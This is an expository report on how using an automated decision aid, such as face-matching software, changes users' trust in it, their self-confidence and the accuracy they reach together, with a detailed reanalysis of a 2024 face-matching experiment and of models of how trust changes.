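# How using an automated decision aid changes trust in the aid, confidence in oneself, and joint accuracy

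## Trust, self-confidence and joint accuracy: what is being asked

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer while a person makes the final decision. For example, when a border officer compares a traveller's face with his passport photograph, her screen might show SAME or DIFFERENT from software that has compared the same two images. She can follow that recommendation or go against it. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray is also a decision aid, and so is a chatbot when someone asks it for a second opinion.

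After a month of working with the screen, the officer may think better or worse of it, and of her own eye for faces. We can't tell from these opinions alone whether she and the screen together let fewer impostors through. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has separate terms for these three things, though researchers do not always use them consistently.

### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

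Trust here means a person's stated expectation that the aid will help her reach the right answer. This follows Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the state of risk that follows from acting, but Lee and See deliberately chose "attitude". They borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust comes early in that sequence, and reliance, meaning whether the officer accepts or overrides the advice, comes at the end. Self-confidence is also an attitude, and here it means her belief in her own ability to match faces without the screen.

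Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the officer hears that a new version of the software makes half as many mistakes, and her trust rises from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale. If every traveller that morning is an easy case on which her judgement matches the software's, she makes the same decisions as she would have before. A refresher course might raise her self-confidence without changing her opinion of the software. If the queue grows and a supervisor wants it shorter, she may start accepting every SAME result with barely a glance, which increases her reliance on the software even though her trust and self-confidence haven't changed.

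Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed the experiments that measured both trust and behaviour and concluded that the two do not correlate closely enough for one to stand in for the other. Researchers often make the substitution anyway. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, openly infer that a user who hands a task to the machine rates the machine above themselves. They used choices because recording them doesn't interrupt the work as a questionnaire would. But at the passport desk, someone might use the machine more because the queue is long, and the same inference would wrongly treat this as a rise in trust.

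Researchers often combine the two attitudes into one number, relative trust, which is the trust rating minus the self-confidence rating. An officer who gives the screen 8 and herself 6 has a relative trust of 2. If both ratings rise by one point after a month's use, her relative trust is still 2. If relative trust determines reliance, she should rely on the screen as much as before. So when both ratings rise, as they did in a 2024 face-matching experiment, the effect on reliance remains unclear.

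### What "confidence in oneself" can refer to

"How confident are you?" is a poor question to ask someone who has just spent an hour using an aid, because it could refer to three different judgements. The officer might think that she would get 80 travellers in 100 right by herself, which is self-confidence in the sense used here. She might also expect to get 90 right with the aid, but that is a forecast about the pair, and it can go up simply because she has found out that the software is good. Trial confidence is how sure she is of one particular answer, and it may be low for the man now in front of her, who has grown a beard since his photograph was taken.

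The three can differ at the same moment. A person may expect to do well with the aid but think she would do poorly without it. Someone who thinks highly of her own ability will still find some cases hard. If a questionnaire refers only to "your ability at this task", respondents have to decide for themselves whether the task includes using the aid.

### Three benchmarks for joint accuracy

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when the person decides with the aid's advice. A figure of 90% is hard to interpret without a baseline, which can be the accuracy of the person alone, the aid alone, or the better of the two.

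Suppose the officer alone is right in 80 cases of 100, the software alone in 95, and the officer with the software in 90. The software has halved her errors, from 20 to 10, but letting it decide alone would have halved them again, to 5. Her improvement supports giving her the software, but letting her overrule it would be justified on grounds of accuracy only if the two together were more accurate than the software alone.

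Vaccaro and colleagues named the two outcomes in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many experiments. "Human augmentation" means that the team does better than the person alone. "Human-AI synergy", which this report calls collaborative gain, means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. On average, they found augmentation but no synergy. The automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern with far more data. Across 1,955 measured effects, people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone (g = 0.53), but about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

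The second average rests on only 171 effects, because most of the experiments behind the first gave no figure for the AI working alone. Those experiments could show that people improved, but not whether they added anything to what the AI could do by itself. The effects also vary between experiments far more than chance would explain, so neither average can be used to predict the result in a particular workplace. Still, the shortfall also occurs with older automation. Patton notes that operators often lower the team's accuracy below the aid's own because they fail to recognise when its recommendations are correct.

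Collaborative gain does occur. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with proposals from a large language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the better of the two benchmarks (0.484). However, the "human-only" participants already had recommendations from a conventional optimisation algorithm, so nobody worked unaided. The human benchmark was also an average over participants, so someone much better than average could have gained nothing from the model, or done worse with it, without the published figure changing. Similarly, if a border officer is right 98 times in 100 by herself, her joint results with the software should be compared with her own record rather than the software's.

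*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) puts the condition formally. Let L_H, L_AI and L_HAI be the errors that the person, the AI and the team make on the same set of cases. The team achieves complementarity, another word for collaborative gain, if

L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI).

This is a yes-or-no property, so a team that misses by one case fails just as a team that misses by a hundred does. The paper also points out that in some tasks the team can produce an answer that neither party proposed. Two people estimating a weight, or a person and a program, can settle on a number between their estimates. The officer and the screen can only answer SAME or DIFFERENT, so when they disagree, one of them is right, and she can beat both records only by knowing which one to go with.

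### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underutilization "disuse", and the field still uses these terms. With a decision aid, over-reliance means accepting its wrong answers, and under-reliance means overriding its right ones. Lee and See give an example of each from outside the laboratory. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

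Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mainly to false alarms, which they attribute to designers forgetting how rare the event is. Suppose that one traveller in a thousand is an impostor and that the software wrongly shows DIFFERENT for 1% of honest travellers. Per thousand travellers, the officer then sees about ten false alarms and at most one true one, so DIFFERENT is wrong at least nine times in ten. An officer who learns to ignore it has drawn a reasonable conclusion from experience, but she will probably ignore it when the traveller is an impostor too.

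Misuse and disuse are behaviours. Lee and See provide the matching terms for attitudes, using calibration to mean how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust may lead to misuse, but an officer can overrate the software for years without harm if it happens to be right whenever she follows it. Calibration applies to self-confidence in the same way, by comparing it with the person's own measured accuracy.

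Trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely that trust follows a particular function of the system or a particular moment. If software is right 99% of the time on recent photographs and 80% on ten-year-old ones, an officer who trusts it equally on both may have about the right level of trust overall, but too much on the older photographs, where her own judgement might have helped.

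Okamura and Yamada redefined overtrust as believing that an aid is more accurate than oneself when it is in fact less accurate. The ordinary definition compares the user's estimate of the aid's accuracy with its true accuracy. By that standard, an officer who believes the software is right 99 times in 100, when the true figure is 95, overtrusts it, even if she would be right only 80 times alone and so does best by following it. Okamura and Yamada's definition is more useful for predicting joint accuracy because it depends on whether relying on the aid is the right decision. It requires measuring the person's unaided ability, which many experiments do not do.

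### Where trust comes from

A trust rating taken after a session with an aid depends on more than what happened in that session. Hoff and Bashir's model, which many later papers use, separates trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before they use the system. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as the weather and the road for a driver, or the light and the queue for our officer. Learned trust comes from experience.

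Only learned trust comes from use, and some of it comes from using other systems. Okamura and Yamada, following Hoff and Bashir, split it into initial learned trust, which a person has before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during the interaction. An officer who used a rival product at her last posting arrives with some initial learned trust. Any learned trust she gains over a month with the new aid is dynamic. If she rates her trust higher at the end of the month, the increase could reflect dynamic learned trust, or it could reflect the conditions at the time, such as a quiet afternoon and good light.

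*Trust in automated vehicles* includes self-confidence among the personal characteristics that situational trust depends on. If this is right, ratings of trust and self-confidence are not independent, and a change in one may partly explain a change in the other.

### Advice at once, or advice after a first answer

Most experiments on decision aids use one of two designs. In one, the participant sees the case and the aid's advice together, or nearly so, and then gives a single answer, as at the passport desk. In the other, the participant answers first, then sees the advice and may revise, so the researcher can observe each change of mind. In the first design, the researcher does not know what the participant would have answered alone on that case, and has to estimate unaided accuracy from a separate set of cases. If the participant accepts wrong advice, the researcher cannot tell whether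 the advice misled her or she would have made the same mistake without it.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, compared immediate advice with a variant of the answer-first design. Participants viewed about 200 slides of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, as one was in about half of the slides. In one experiment, participants saw the result from a "contrast detector" before they answered. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as more misuse than disuse. That is true of the error rates, but not necessarily of the number of errors. If an aid were right in 90 of 100 cases, the same rates would produce about 12 errors when it was right and about 3 when it was wrong.

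In the other experiments, participants answered before they saw the detector's verdict and could not revise their answers. Afterwards they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons, at 50 cents for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to automation bias, the habit of using a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of searching for oneself, which cannot occur when the cue comes last. But the experiments also differed in what they measured, since one counted errors slide by slide and the others recorded a single choice about money at the end.

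The order also affects what a confidence rating on a single trial means. Participants in both set-ups rated how certain they were of each decision, but those who had already seen the detector's output were rating an answer that it had either supported or contradicted. Their ratings are therefore a poor measure of their confidence in their own eyesight.

### The links in the question

Using an automated decision aid may affect joint accuracy in three steps. Use changes people's ratings of their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves, those ratings change how much they rely on the aid, and reliance changes joint accuracy. Any of these steps can fail, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

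Using an aid does not always raise people's ratings of their trust in it. *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment that presented an AI's advice in several ways, found no rise in trust in any condition. Participants who began with high trust tended to lower it and those who began in the middle tended to raise it, although some drift of this sort appears whenever people answer the same question twice. Patton's review found that trust ratings are only loosely related to reliance. Reliance may also affect trust. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that depending on a machine raises trust in it, because people want to trust what they depend on. The officer who began waving travellers through to shorten the queue might end the month with a better opinion of the software simply from having depended on it.

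Relying more on the software raises joint accuracy if the user stops overriding its correct answers, and lowers it if she stops catching its mistakes. Her ratings of the software and of herself could be the same in both cases.

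## A face-matching experiment in which both ratings rose

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave 160 people a simplified version of the passport officer's task. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces alone and then another 40 with a decision aid. They rated both the aid and their own ability before and after using the aid, and on average both ratings rose slightly. The researchers knew how accurate the aid was and measured how accurate people were without it, so the ratings can be compared with actual accuracy. This was the second of the paper's two experiments, and the figures below come from it unless marked as Experiment 1.

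### The task and the aid

Carragher and colleagues recruited adults living in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants needed no experience of checking identities. The faces came from the short form of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2, which has 80 pairs of photographs of strangers. Half of the pairs show the same person and half show two different people. The researchers split the pairs into two sets of equal difficulty and varied which set came with the aid, so that any remaining difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for an effect of the aid.

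Both faces stayed on the screen until the participant answered "same" or "different". In the aided half, a line below the question showed a facial recognition system's answer, SAME or DIFFERENT. This advice appeared at the same time as the faces, so participants did not first judge those pairs on their own.

The system was a simulation closely based on a real program. Such programs turn each face into a list of numbers, calculate how similar two lists are, and report a match if the similarity passes a threshold. The real program got 78 of the 80 pairs right. Carragher and colleagues wanted each set to include one error on a matching pair and one on a non-matching pair, so they also showed the wrong answer for the two other pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the threshold. Every participant therefore used an aid that was right on 38 of 40 pairs, or 95%.

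Participants knew this figure. The instructions stated it, a reminder repeated it just before the aided half, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who could not pick it out at the end. Participants got feedback only on three example pairs, where they saw the aid give two right answers and one wrong one. Someone who disagreed with the aid on a later pair never found out which of them was right. If a typical participant's mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, she would have agreed with it on about 32 of the 40 pairs and not known who was right on the other eight. So something other than seeing the aid's results raised her trust in it.

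### When each question came

Participants answered the questions at three points. Before seeing any test pairs, they rated their confidence in their face-matching ability, estimated what percentage they would get right, and said whether they would do better or worse than the average person.

Participants completed the main questionnaire after the 40 unaided pairs, the three examples and the reminder about the 95%. They rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence in their own ability to match faces accurately and their trust in the system to do the same. The researchers used these two ratings to calculate relative trust, a measure from Lee and Moray's 1994 work. Participants also reported whether they trusted the system to help them, whether they thought they or the system was more accurate, whether they would rather have the system or another person as a partner, and what accuracy they expected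 from each.

Participants then judged the 40 aided pairs and filled in the questionnaire again. The session took 16 minutes on average, so only a few minutes separated the two sets of ratings. When they gave the first ratings, participants had just judged 40 pairs on their own but had seen the aid deal with only three.

### How far the ratings moved

The table compares answers given just before and just after the aided half. The last three rows show the number of people out of 160. Carragher and colleagues report how many people switched in each direction, which gives the totals after the aided half.

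| Measure | Before use | After use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence (0 to 10) | 5.90 | 6.26 | +0.36 |
| Trust in the aid (0 to 10) | 7.46 | 7.78 | +0.32 |
| Relative trust | 1.56 | 1.52 | −0.04 |
| Estimated unaided accuracy | 64.2% | 69.1% | +4.9 points |
| Trusted the aid to help (after use: said it had helped) | 130 | 138 | +8 |
| Would prefer the aid to a human partner | 126 | 134 | +8 |
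| Believed the aid more accurate than themselves | 134 | 124 | −10 |

Both rises are small. Each rating rose by an average of a third of a point, as if one participant in three had moved up by one point and the rest had not changed. The ratings varied between people with a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so each rise is about 0.18 standard deviations.

Carragher and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Before collecting the data, they registered seven predictions, all about accuracy, and the data supported all seven. The paper doesn't report a significance test for either rise in the ratings, or the correlation between people's first and second ratings that a reader would need to calculate one. With 160 people, rises of this size would be significant at the usual 5% level if that correlation was about 0.34 or higher. When people answer the same question twice within a quarter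 of an hour, their answers usually correlate more strongly than that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rises.

The counts of people are weaker evidence. Carragher and colleagues point out that 14 of the 30 people who had not trusted the aid (46.7%) said afterwards that it had helped them, while only 6 of the 130 who had trusted it (4.6%) said that it had not. The percentages differ so much mostly because few people began as distrusters. The switches split 14 to 6 in the aid's favour on this question, 11 to 3 in its favour on the choice of partner, and 19 to 9 against it on who was more accurate. If switches in either direction were equally likely, splits at least this uneven would occur about 12%, 6% and 9% of the time, so none of the three is significant at the 5% level. The wording of the question about help also changed, from whether people trusted the aid to help to whether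 it had helped. Someone could sincerely answer no to the first and yes to the second without having changed her attitude.

Later work reports the finding with fewer qualifications. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, write that trust improved with use, citing the nearly 50% of distrusters who came to trust the aid. They do not mention the six people who went from trusting the aid to distrusting it.

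After the session, participants on average trusted the aid somewhat more, but their confidence in themselves rose by almost the same amount, so their relative trust in the aid hardly changed. When they had to choose between themselves and the aid, their answers even shifted slightly towards themselves.

### Estimates moved back towards the truth

Unlike confidence ratings, participants' estimates of their own accuracy can be checked against their actual scores. Before they started, participants expected to get 71.9% of the pairs right without help. After judging 40 pairs alone, they lowered this estimate to 64.2%, although they had got 82.2% right. After the aided half, they put their unaided accuracy at 69.1%, about five points higher than their previous estimate but still 13 points too low.

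So the late increase in self-confidence was a partial recovery from underconfidence, and it would be a mistake to describe it as people becoming overconfident. Carragher and colleagues leave open whether the aid contributed to the increase or people were simply returning to their first opinion.

Participants rated their confidence in their ability to match faces accurately, but the question did not specify whether to count the aid's help. For the final estimate, they judged how they would have done on the aided pairs without the system. That estimate also rose, by about 0.29 standard deviations, which makes it less likely that confidence ratings rose only because participants were now thinking of their work with the aid.

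Participants also underrated the aid, though by less than they underrated themselves. Before using it, they estimated its accuracy at 88.0% on average, although they had read that it was 95%. Half of them estimated 95% or more, but a minority gave much lower figures (one person said 19%), which pulled the average down. On average, participants thought the aid was 24 points more accurate than they were, when the real gap was 13. Those who ended the session feeling somewhat more capable relative to the aid had therefore, on average, moved in the right direction.

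Although the average self-assessment moved towards the truth, individuals' self-confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Ratings given before and after the unaided pairs correlated 0.12 and 0.09 with accuracy on those pairs. Ratings given before and after using the aid correlated −0.14 and −0.09 with accuracy in the aided half. None of these four correlations differed reliably from zero. Percentage estimates tracked accuracy slightly better, with those given after the unaided half correlating 0.18 with the accuracy people had just achieved.

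### Accuracy with the aid

Accuracy rose from 82.2% without the aid to 91.3% with it, so errors in a set of 40 pairs fell from about seven to three and a half. Accepting every answer from the aid would have resulted in two errors.

The experiment had no group that judged both halves alone, so practice might account for some of the gain. An earlier series of experiments makes this unlikely. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used the same arrangement with a different face test and included groups that worked alone throughout. In the first two experiments, those groups' accuracy went from 74.9% to 75.1% and from 76.6% to 76.9%, while people who got the aid in the second half improved by 8 and 10 points. These groups do not show whether the ratings would have risen without an aid, because Carragher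 and Hancock asked for opinions only at the end.

Participants in the 2024 experiment knew that they could reach about 95% accuracy by copying every answer the aid gave, but most seem to have expected to do worse. Asked beforehand how accurate they would be with its help, they said 81.5% on average. Of the 160 participants, 127 predicted a figure below 95% and only 12 a figure above it. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have foreseen that they would override some correct answers, or may have disregarded the 95% when they imagined the task. Participants did about ten points better than they had predicted.

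### Ratings before use predicted the improvement

The registered predictions concerned who would benefit most. Raw improvement would be a misleading measure, because someone who already gets 38 pairs right has little room to improve. Carragher and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible improvement:

(aided accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (100% − unaided accuracy).

A person who goes from 26 correct alone to 33 with the aid removes half of her 14 errors and scores 50%, as does a person who goes from 36 to 38 by removing two of four errors. Skilled people can get very low scores by making only a few more errors with the aid. Going from 38 correct to 36 scores −100%, and the lowest score in the sample was −300%. The researchers used rank-based statistics, which keep such scores from dominating the result. They left out three people who had made no errors alone, since the formula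 would divide by zero. With the aid, those three made one, two and three errors.

Relative trust before use correlated 0.32 with the share of possible improvement. The correlations were weaker for trust alone (0.18) and self-confidence alone (−0.17), probably because some people tend to give high ratings to both the aid and themselves (the two ratings correlated 0.29). Subtracting self-confidence from trust removes much of that tendency. Relative trust was also nearly unrelated to unaided accuracy (−0.06), so the result does not come from weak face-matchers trusting the aid more and having more to gain.

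A correlation of 0.32 is moderate and leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. The simpler questions gave similar results. People who believed the aid was more accurate than they were achieved a median of 60% of their possible improvement, compared with 22% for the 25 who believed the opposite. The 130 who said they trusted the aid gained a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who did not gained 6.25. Even the trusting group finished below 95% on average. The researchers could not assign people to trust or distrust the aid, so some other difference between these people may have produced both the trust and the gain.

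The timing of the questions matters for this result. Experiment 1 reanalysed data from 101 people in Carragher and Hancock's two earlier experiments. Each person had judged 84 pairs of faces alone and 84 with an aid that was 97.6% accurate, and average accuracy rose from 75.8% alone to 85.0% with the aid. The 50 who said they would choose a computer's help another time gained 12.9 percentage points, and the 51 who would choose a person's gained 5.6. The 72 who rated the computer as better than themselves gained 10.2 points, and the other 29 gained 6.6. But participants answered all of these questions after the task, when people who had found the aid useful might well say they liked it.

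In Experiment 2, the researchers tested their predictions using only answers participants gave before using the aid. Participants who preferred a computer partner still tended to improve more, but the link was weaker. By a rough conversion of the published statistics, a random participant who preferred the computer would have improved more than a random participant who preferred a human about 71% of the time in Experiment 1 and about 62% of the time in Experiment 2. The experiments used different faces and slightly different wording, so the drop is only weak evidence that part of the link in Experiment 1 had formed during use.

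### Trust and the aid's two errors

More trust should make people accept more of the aid's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones, and there are signs that it did. The aid was wrong on four pairs. For each of these, half of the participants saw no advice and the other half saw the wrong advice. On the two pairs they saw without advice, trusting and distrusting participants did about equally well, averaging 1.55 and 1.57 right. On the two with wrong advice, trusting participants averaged 1.06 right and distrusting participants 1.33.

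The difference is about a quarter of a pair per person, while the trusting group's median improvement across the whole set was about one and a half pairs larger than the distrusting group's. With this aid, trusting people therefore lost less on its errors than they gained on the other pairs. The comparison on the errors was also exploratory (p = 0.044) and rests on two errors per person and only 30 distrusting people, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. Across the whole sample, people corrected about 1.1 of the aid's two errors but overrode about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers, so their average was below 95%.

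### The people who did better than the aid

Some people scored well above the average. Of the 160 participants, 37 did better than the aid alone; 15 of them got all 40 aided pairs right and 22 missed only one. Another 37 matched the aid's 95% accuracy exactly, but only eight of these accepted every answer it gave. Eight others in this group corrected both of the aid's errors but overrode two of its correct answers.

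Luck must account for some of the perfect scores. If all 160 people had the same 91.3% chance of being right on every pair, about four would get 40 out of 40 and about 20 would get at least 39. The actual numbers were 15 and 37, so some people were better at this than others. But a perfect score on one short test is weak evidence of how well that person would do on the next.

Beating the aid also doesn't prove that the aid helped, since one of the 22 had scored 100% alone. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) counted how many of their 94 participants were more accurate than an AI that was right about 93% of the time. The counts were 30, 31 and 40 in three blocks of face pairs with the AI's advice, and 30 in a block without advice.

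Carragher and colleagues describe their best performers as people who are skilled at matching faces and who also trust automation. Participants who reached 95% or more with the aid had averaged 85.7% without it, compared with 79.2% for everyone else, which supports the claim about skill. But the fifteen with perfect scores had averaged only slightly higher without the aid (86.2%) than those who only matched the aid (85.1%). The evidence for trust is indirect because it comes from correlations across the whole sample, and the paper does not report the fifteen people's own ratings.

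The faces were also easier than the researchers had intended. People who took the test during its development averaged 76.4% without help, about six points less than these participants. Hua and colleagues also got high unaided scores in their first experiment with this test, and suspected that these left too little room for the aid to make a difference. They then switched to harder faces, removed them after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and asked for an answer before showing the advice. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with an aid that was 92.3% accurate. The improvement was larger than in 2024, but people ended up 13 points below the aid instead of four.

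### What the data could still show

The links between ratings and performance in Experiment 2 all use ratings from before the aided half. Carragher and colleagues did not test whether the people whose trust or self-confidence rose most also improved most, or whether a rise went with accepting more of the aid's errors. Average relative trust was about 1.5 both before and after, which could mean that the 160 people barely changed their minds, or that half moved sharply towards the aid and half sharply away from it.

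The data are public on the Open Science Framework, so anyone could check whether changes in the ratings went together with changes in accuracy, but not whether the new ratings altered anyone's later decisions, because nobody used the aid again after the second questionnaire. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data set from which Experiment 1 comes, comparing people's aided performance with statistical models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. No published reanalysis of Experiment 2 has come to light.

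## How using an aid changes trust in it

People start using an aid with some idea of how good it will be. In most models of learned trust, their trust rises if the aid does better than they expected and falls if it does worse. An excellent aid can therefore lose the trust of someone who expected it to be perfect, while a mediocre one can gain the trust of someone who expected very little. Experimental results fit these models only some of the time.

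### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this idea into a formula. For each person they keep two running totals, α for evidence that the aid works and β for evidence that it doesn't. They predict that the person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, will be

trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed before using the aid. The model is named after the beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose mean is α/(α + β). As α and β grow, each new outcome changes trust less, so trust moves a lot at first and then settles.

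Suppose a passport officer starts with α = 8 and β = 2, as if she had already seen the software succeed eight times and fail twice. Her trust is 0.80. She then watches it get 38 travellers right and two wrong. If each success and each failure adds 1, she finishes with α = 46 and β = 4, and her trust rises to 0.92. If each failure adds 5 instead, she finishes with α = 46 and β = 12, and her trust falls to 0.79. The same record can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on how much weight an officer gives to failures.

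Her trust rises if the weighted share of successes in the new evidence is higher than the trust she started with. With failures counting five times, that share is 38/48, or 0.79, just below her 0.80. An officer who started at 0.60 would have gained trust from the same 40 travellers, even with failures weighted so heavily. How firmly she holds her first opinion matters too. Starting from 80 and 20 instead of 8 and 2, with equal weights, she would only reach 0.84. In the long run her starting point stops mattering, and for an aid of accuracy a, trust settles at

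a·w_s / (a·w_s + (1 − a)·w_f).

For software that is right 95% of the time, this is 0.95 with equal weights and 0.79 with failures counting five times.

A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it, even if the two have equal weight. After 8 successes and 2 failures, one more success raises the officer's trust from 0.80 to 0.82, while one more failure lowers it to 0.73, a change four times as large. She already expected success, so she learns little from another one. A sharp drop in trust after an error therefore does not by itself show that people are unfair to machines.

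Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick and checked the drones' pictures for threats, using alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, the model predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had simplified both to use only the drones' record.

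For most people, the model fit best when it gave failures more weight than successes. It did not fit some people at all. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose ratings fluctuated, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however well the drones performed. Four of the 39 people reported almost no trust for nearly the whole experiment.

The model assumes that the aid's ability stays constant and that people find out immediately whether it was right. It also implies that the order of the aid's successes and failures doesn't affect the officer's final trust, because two failures at the start of her shift give her the same totals as two at the end. All three points matter for the experiments below.

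People also hear about aids from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the model to teams. When a colleague trusts the machine more than a person does, it adds to her α an amount that depends on the size of that gap and on how much she trusts the colleague. Under this model, our officer could come to trust the software more after talking to a colleague at lunch, without having seen another traveller. If she filled in a questionnaire that afternoon, the rise would look like the result of using the software.

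### Learning without feedback

An officer at a passport desk rarely finds out whether the software was right. What she does see is whether it agrees with her. If its accuracy is a, hers is h, and their errors are independent, the two will give the same answer in a share of cases equal to

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

The first term covers the cases that both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong, where they must agree because only one wrong answer is available. With a = 0.95 and h = 0.82, agreement is 0.79, so she and the software disagree about one traveller in five. The software is right in roughly four out of five of those disagreements. If she counts every disagreement as the software's mistake, she will conclude that it is right 79% of the time, and with equal weights her trust will settle there instead of at 0.95.

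How much she can learn depends on how good she is herself. The formula can be rewritten as

agreement = (1 − h) + a(2h − 1),

so a ten-point improvement in the software raises agreement by 6.4 points if she is right 82% of the time, and by only 2 points if she is right 60% of the time. If she is guessing, with h = 0.5, agreement is always 0.5. She would agree with a perfect program exactly as often as with a coin, and would learn nothing about either. This is awkward, because the people who most need an aid are the least able to judge it in this way.

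A user also needs to know her own accuracy to interpret how often she agrees with the aid. Someone with the average beliefs from the 2024 face-matching experiment (that she was 64% accurate and the aid 88%) should expect to agree with the aid on 61% of pairs, but the true accuracies imply 79%. Seeing more agreement than they expected might explain why Carragher and colleagues found participants' trust slightly higher after use. This is a conjecture, since participants may never have formed their own answers to compare with the aid's.

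The assumption that the officer's and the software's errors are independent is also a strong one. A blurred photograph may cause both to err. If she were wrong in every case where the software was wrong, their agreement would rise from 79% to 87%. This would probably reassure her, although neither would be any more accurate.

### How much each success or failure counts

The classic evidence on how trust changes comes from a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while the equipment worked, and dropped sharply when a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* found much the same pattern when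 people worked beside a robot. Trust in a reliable robot rose over five tasks, but most of the individual increases were too small to detect. With an unreliable robot, most of the individual drops were large enough to detect.

In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues again used their slides of camouflaged soldiers. Participants started with a favourable view of the aid, but seeing it make errors lowered their trust in it, even when it was reliable.

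Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, designed an experiment to show how people respond when an aid often errs and whether it matters if they were right themselves, which two pump faults in 60 trials can't show. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then tried to pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right, which also told them whether the aid was right, since there were only two options. After every pair, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

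| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The table leaves out two combinations that almost never occurred, in which people rejected advice that agreed with their own first answer.

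Wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice, which supports Yang and colleagues' claim that failures have the stronger effect. The ratio alone doesn't show that people gave failures extra weight, because the Beta model predicts a ratio of three even with equal weights when trust is 0.75, and average trust finished between 57 and 82 points.

The final ratings are more informative. After the last pair, trust averaged 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. If we read these ratings as the Beta model does and assume that trust had settled after 40 trials, a failure counted between about 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. This estimate is rough, and people who rate their trust at 80 may not mean that the aid is right 80% of the time. Still, it suggests that the fivefold weight in the officer's example is extreme. With a weight of 2, her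 trust would have finished at 0.88, and it would have fallen only if it had started above about 0.90. We should expect trust in an aid that is right 95% of the time to rise modestly among most people who can see how well it performs.

Yang and colleagues found that trust in an aid depended on the consequences of its errors as well as the errors themselves. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer because of wrong advice, but by only 3.7 when they ignored the advice and were right, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome.

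They also found that correct advice raised trust more when the person had been wrong at first (+1.9) than when she had already been right (+1.2). They list this among the ways people are irrational, which seems harsh, because advice that corrects her mistake is better evidence that the aid will help her than advice that repeats what she already thought. Skilled people should therefore gain trust more slowly, since most of the aid's right answers only confirm theirs.

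The aid's overall accuracy did not detectably affect the size of these changes. People ended up trusting the 90% accurate aid more because they had fewer occasions to lose trust in it.

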